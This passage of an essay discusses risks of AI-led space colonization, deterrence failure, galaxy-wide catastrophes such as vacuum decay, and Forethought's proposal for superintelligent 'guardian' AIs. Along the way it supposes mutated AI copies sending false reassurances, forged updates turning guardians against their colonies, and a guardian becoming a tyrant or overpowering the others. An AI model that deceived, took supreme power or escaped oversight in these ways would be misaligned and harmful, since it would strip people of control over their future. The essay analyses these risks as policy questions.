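People on Earth partly escape it by living under governments, but Torres doubts that a cosmic government could act in time. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light years away. A police ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take some 80 years to get there, and its first report would take another 20 to come back. Torres also expects deterrence to fail. A threat to strike back works only if the victim can tell who attacked, which would be hard with billions of civilisations in space. A colony that could not rely on deterrence might strike first in case its neighbour attacked one day.

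Copies of one AI would have less to fear from each other. Two colonies with the same impartial goal gain nothing by fighting, and each knows how the other was built to reason. But neither can be sure that the other still has the original goal, because messages arrive late and a mutated copy could send the same reassurances as a faithful one.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković argues that aggression and territorial behaviour come from natural selection, and that civilisations of machines or uploaded minds would lose them. His argument is too optimistic about self-replicating probes, because selection can act on them too if their goals vary, as in Hanson's race for empty stars. Even without inherited aggression, an AI could also treat a neighbour as an obstacle to its goal.

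His case against wars of plunder is stronger. Defenders would have the advantage in battle and, if desperate, could destroy whatever the invaders had come for, while the invaders could find undefended stars elsewhere. A colony that wanted to spread its beliefs would need fewer resources to do so by radio than with warships. Ćirković also calculates that scattering the Galaxy's stars would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns. But none of this rules out a frightened colony striking first, since its aim would be to remove a threat rather than to plunder.

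Ćirković objects most strongly to treating diversity as a danger. People on Earth will also become more diverse as technology advances, and they live within easy reach of one another. If diversity leads to war, the argument for preventing it is even stronger on Earth than in space. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and says that history's greatest evils came from attempts to force people to be alike. That history is a reason not to make existing colonies uniform or stop rival groups from launching, but it has less bearing on a fleet that is uniform from the start, which has no dissenters to suppress.

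### How one colony could destroy the rest

Even without a war, a single careless colony might be enough to destroy a galaxy. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Jordan Stone discusses several speculative ways this could happen. One is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and an experiment with enough energy might tip it into a more stable one. A bubble with different physical laws would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone also worries about self-replicating probes built as weapons, ideas so harmful that they ruin any civilisation that learns them, and faster-than-light travel. He guesses that at least half of all such dangers remain undiscovered.

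Extra colonies protect against an asteroid, but each one is also another place where a danger that can spread everywhere could start. Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

If each of *n* independent colonies has a probability *r* of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

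1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The table uses an invented risk of one in a million per colony.

| Independent colonies | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

In a galaxy of 100 billion colonies, the total risk would stay below 1% only if each colony's risk were below about one in 10 trillion.

Each independent colony raises the chance of a good outcome but also adds to this risk, which is a problem for the hedge. Suppose each colony has a 20% chance of good values, a 1% chance of causing a galaxy-wide catastrophe, and a 79% chance of being mistaken but harmless. With n colonies, the chance that at least one is good and none causes a catastrophe is 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ.

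| Independent colonies | Chance of a good colony and no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

In this example the best number of independent colonies is 14. With more than 160, the builders would do better to launch identical copies that all turn out the same way, since these have a 20% chance of success however many there are. Stone, following Ord, also concludes that there is a best number. Nobody yet has the facts needed to find it, such as how quickly isolated colonies' values drift.

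Stone remarks that sending the same AI systems to every star might reduce the danger, because they would all do roughly the same thing. The chance of a catastrophe would then be very close to either 0 or 1. If the AI's reasoning never leads it to try a dangerous experiment, a million copies are as safe as one. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that it does, the risk for the whole fleet stays at one in a million, instead of rising to 63% as it would if each system's risk were independent.

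Copying does not help if the risk comes from chance events at each star. If every copy runs an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and the accidents are independent, a million copies again face a 63% risk of at least one accident. Copies could also make different decisions after learning different things.

All these figures hold only if a galaxy-wide catastrophe is physically possible. Stone puts the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". If each colony's one-in-a-million risk exists only when such catastrophes are possible, the total risk for a million colonies falls from 63% to between 13% and 44%. Adding colonies could not raise it above 70%, because the same laws of physics apply to all of them. Stone also thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations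 tended to reach the same moral conclusions.

Estimates for particular dangers are just as uncertain. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that somebody with the most advanced technology possible could trigger vacuum decay on purpose. Ćirković calls the instability of empty space pure speculation. He cites a rule from risk analysis that a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk, traditionally an asteroid impact with a probability of about one in 100 million per year. This rule suits a civilisation on one planet, but if 100 billion colonies each ran a risk of that size, we would expect 1,000 accidents per year, each of which could destroy the Galaxy.

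Stone considers several ways to reduce the danger. Each colony's resources could be capped below what a catastrophe would require, but somebody would have to enforce the cap. If the colonies enforced it together, a few dissenting colonies could combine their resources and break it. A single enforcer might be more effective, but Stone worries that its power to monitor messages and draw borders would conflict with free will. He favours none of these plans and thinks work on making AI safe is more useful for now.

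### Forethought's guardian

Forethought's proposal, published in August 2026, would give every colony its own enforcer, a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does nothing but protect people and their property.

The guardian has to be local because distant punishment comes too late. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer that somebody else spend the resources to punish it. If defence is stronger than attack, they might also be unable to stop a colony from causing enormous suffering inside its own borders.

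Each guardian would enforce a short universal code that requires colonies to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

To enforce even this short code, the guardian would have to be stronger than anything else in its star system. It would monitor industrial growth and the colonists' use of computers, and make sure that any new superintelligent AI was either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it. It would also inspect every departing probe. If a society of monks wanted to found monasteries at another star, the guardian would check that their probe carried a copy of the guardian and obeyed the rules against wasteful racing, but it would not check what they planned to preach.

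The guardian might also collect taxes for shared projects, such as defence against aliens, and it could enforce contracts between colonies that chose to use it. Forethought imagines a bargain in which Earl, on Earth, devotes some of his resources to computers that produce pure happiness, and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. Earl can't tell from Earth whether Andy is running the copies, and if Andy cheated, Earl would keep up his side for more than two million years before finding out. A guardian in Andromeda could check Andy's computers for him. Colonies with different values could then make some of the bargains that distance would otherwise prevent.

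The guardian would rely on error correction and safeguards against goal drift, the same methods that could maintain a value monoculture. Forethought wants the expected number of guardian failures in the whole future to be far below one. With 20 billion reachable galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and a colony at every star, the chance of failure per colony would have to be well below one in 2 × 10²¹. Error-correcting codes could meet that standard for random copying errors, but they would also preserve any flaw in the original design.

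Guardians would also need to be aboard the first probe that is fast enough to win a race for space or advanced enough to cause a catastrophe. A guardian sent later might never catch up, or might find the colony too strong to control. Forethought therefore suggests that it may be better to delay expansion until people have thought carefully about the code and know which dangers are physically possible.

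### Updates, expiry and the condition for support

Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example if everyone voted for a new prohibition. But collecting votes from across the Milky Way and announcing the result would take more than 200,000 years, and the most distant colonies would eventually stop receiving updates. Forethought hopes that few warnings about new dangers will be needed, because scientists will have discovered most of them before the first launch.

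Some moral discoveries may come only after the guardian's code is set. Forethought admits that the proposal is a form of lock-in, and says it is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. A code too hard to change could block moral progress, but one too easy to change would let a rogue group rewrite it. A forged update would be especially dangerous because it could turn every guardian that accepted it against its own colony.

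The guardians might also switch themselves off once probes had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had cut the galaxies off from one another. A catastrophe in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But a colony could still create enormous suffering after its guardian had gone, so the case for switching the guardians off depends on which harms they are meant to prevent.

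That expiry date would be billions of years away. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse much sooner unless their members renew them. It gives the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations to replace them started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

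A renewal date would be harder to apply to guardians. If the colonies near Earth voted to renew theirs and those at the far edge of the Galaxy let theirs lapse, the far colonies could launch unguarded probes or endanger everyone else. A guardian would also have to accept a vote to remove it, because by design nobody in the colony could force it to leave.

Forethought supports the proposal only if people can build an AI that provably enforces this narrow code and nothing more. Without strong guarantees of this, it "would probably oppose" the idea. It says nobody should trust a present-day government with such powers, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. But it expects that secure AI systems with precisely limited tasks will eventually be possible.

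### The property rights behind the proposal

Forethought took the idea of a common guardian from a supplement on space governance to *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, governments delay superintelligent AI until 2040. The supplement mentions the guardian only in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought also credits Avi Parrack, who suggested in a forum comment that a powerful enforcement system could be "verifiably restrained".

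A guardian that protects property also protects whatever distribution of property it starts with. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises the scenario's epilogue for this. People there receive claims to resources in space and can sell them, so those who were rich before advanced AI arrived can buy other people's galaxies. The essay accepts that even the poorest would be wealthy by today's standards, but argues that more energy means a longer life in the very long run, so the owner of one galaxy might die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. The essay compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade.

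The same process would weaken a hedge. If ten thousand groups each started with one galaxy and a hundred rich buyers acquired all the galaxies, those buyers' values would determine what happened in every one, and the guardians would protect the result.

The essay proposes banning the sale of the claims, which would leave more owners and therefore probably more values. It also proposes giving out space in stages, one shell 1,000 light years thick at a time, so that later generations could correct mistakes in the first allocation. The AI 2040 supplement discusses a similar plan to release a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium.

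A reader of the essay objected that people could claim more shares by cloning themselves, and the author suggested counting clones as one owner. An AI that can copy itself makes this problem much larger. A fleet with a single goal could claim millions of shares if each copy counted as a separate owner. Counting all copies as one owner would require somebody to decide when two copies had diverged enough to become two owners.

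### Common rules or a monoculture of power

Colonies under guardians could have different terminal goals, so they would not necessarily form a value monoculture. But the same AI, or AIs enforcing the same code, would hold supreme power in all of them. Whether this still allows a hedge depends on which decisions the colonists could make for themselves.

| Decision | Could colonies differ? |
|---|---|
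| What to value and how to live | Yes, within the code |
| Whether to revise their own values | Yes, within the code |
| Whether to launch a probe without a guardian | No |
| What counts as property, or as astronomical suffering | No, unless the guardians' interpretations diverged |
| Whether to remove the guardian | No |

A strong reason to keep the code short is that mistakenly leaving something out would damage the hedge less than mistakenly putting something in. If the code covered only the suffering of biological creatures, some colonies might mistreat digital minds without interference, but a colony that valued those minds could still treat them well. If the code wrongly banned digital minds, every colony would lose whatever good they might have brought.

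The guardians would have to interpret even a short code. They would have to decide what counts as "suffering" in minds that nobody had foreseen, just as the two probes had to decide what counts as a person. As with the interpreters discussed earlier, a shared ruling could spread one mistake to every colony, while separate rulings could conflict. The guardians would also need to keep learning to stay safe, because a guardian that did not understand a colony's new technology might fail to recognise a weapon.

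The guardian could protect a minority better than defence dominance alone. Under a guardian, the 990 copies in the earlier fleet could not take the stars of the ten independent seeds, even if neighbouring systems were easy to conquer. The rule against astronomical suffering would also answer the objection that mistaken colonies can do more harm than good colonies can make up for, so on this point a guarded fleet would be a better hedge than an unguarded one.

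Other groups would lose something even if the guardian worked perfectly. Forethought accepts that surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility, and that the proposal conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy. A society that objected to any supreme ruler, or to being watched by a machine, could not live as it wished anywhere. Forethought would limit the intrusion by making surveillance only as strict as the danger requires. The guardian might tolerate a few people avoiding their taxes, but no gap in its watch for vacuum decay.

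It compares the guardian with plans that would give up more, such as filling space with computers that produce only happiness, or having a very wise AI make all the important decisions in every star system. It suggests that the guardian may be close to the least lock-in that can avoid a catastrophe.

How much risk from the guardian itself is acceptable depends on what it prevents. In the example of a million colonies, Stone's estimates gave a 13% to 44% chance of a galaxy-wide catastrophe. A guardian that removed this danger but had a 5% chance of becoming a galaxy-wide tyrant would seem worth having if tyranny were no worse than destruction. But tyranny could be much worse, because a guardian with the wrong goal might keep its colonies in misery that nobody had the power to end. The 5% risk would also be harder to justify for anyone who thinks galaxy-wide catastrophes are physically impossible,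 though the guardian might still prevent racing and suffering.

The plan could concentrate power before any probe left. It works only if somebody stops every unguarded launch from the solar system, because one fast probe without a guardian could found a lineage that no guardian controls. A government or company strong enough to do this could probably also decide which values the guarded probes carried. Whether the plan spread many values would then depend on that government or company being willing to let rivals launch, which the guardian's code does not guarantee.

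### Identical or varied guardians

If all guardians shared one design, a single bug could affect every colony. Forethought suggests building guardians in very different ways to enforce the same policy, but points out that more designs mean a greater chance that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, the chance that every guardian is flawed is also 1%. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one design is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The chance that all ten are flawed is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰.

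The expected share of colonies with a flawed guardian is 1% whether the colonies share one design or use ten, so which is safer depends on what a flaw does. If it makes a guardian oppress its own colony, ten designs are a good hedge because they almost certainly leave most colonies free, though they make some oppression more likely. If a flaw lets one colony destroy all the others, ten designs are much worse because they could raise the chance of ruin from 1% to as much as 9.6%.

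The ten designs might also share a flaw, just as AI models from different companies share errors. Suppose half of each design's risk comes from a mistake common to all of them, such as a false assumption about physics. The chance that at least one is flawed would then fall to about 5.4%, but the chance that all ten are flawed would rise from one in 10²⁰ to about one in 200.

Another arrangement would put the same three guardian designs in every colony and have them vote on whether to stop a project. If the designs' flaws are independent and a flawed guardian might always vote the wrong way, the voting rule determines whether the guardians are more likely to wrongly stop a project or wrongly allow one.

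| Rule for stopping a project | Chance that flaws let a dangerous project through | Chance that flaws block a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one guardian can stop it | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three guardians to agree would make both failures much less likely than the 1% risk from a single design. A colony could also use different rules for different decisions. For example, any one guardian might be able to halt an experiment that could cause vacuum decay, while all three would have to agree before they interfered in the colony's politics.

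The vote would protect the colony only as long as no guardian could overpower the other two or persuade them to help it. Each would have to control enough machinery to resist the others, and all three would have to keep this balance through every copy.
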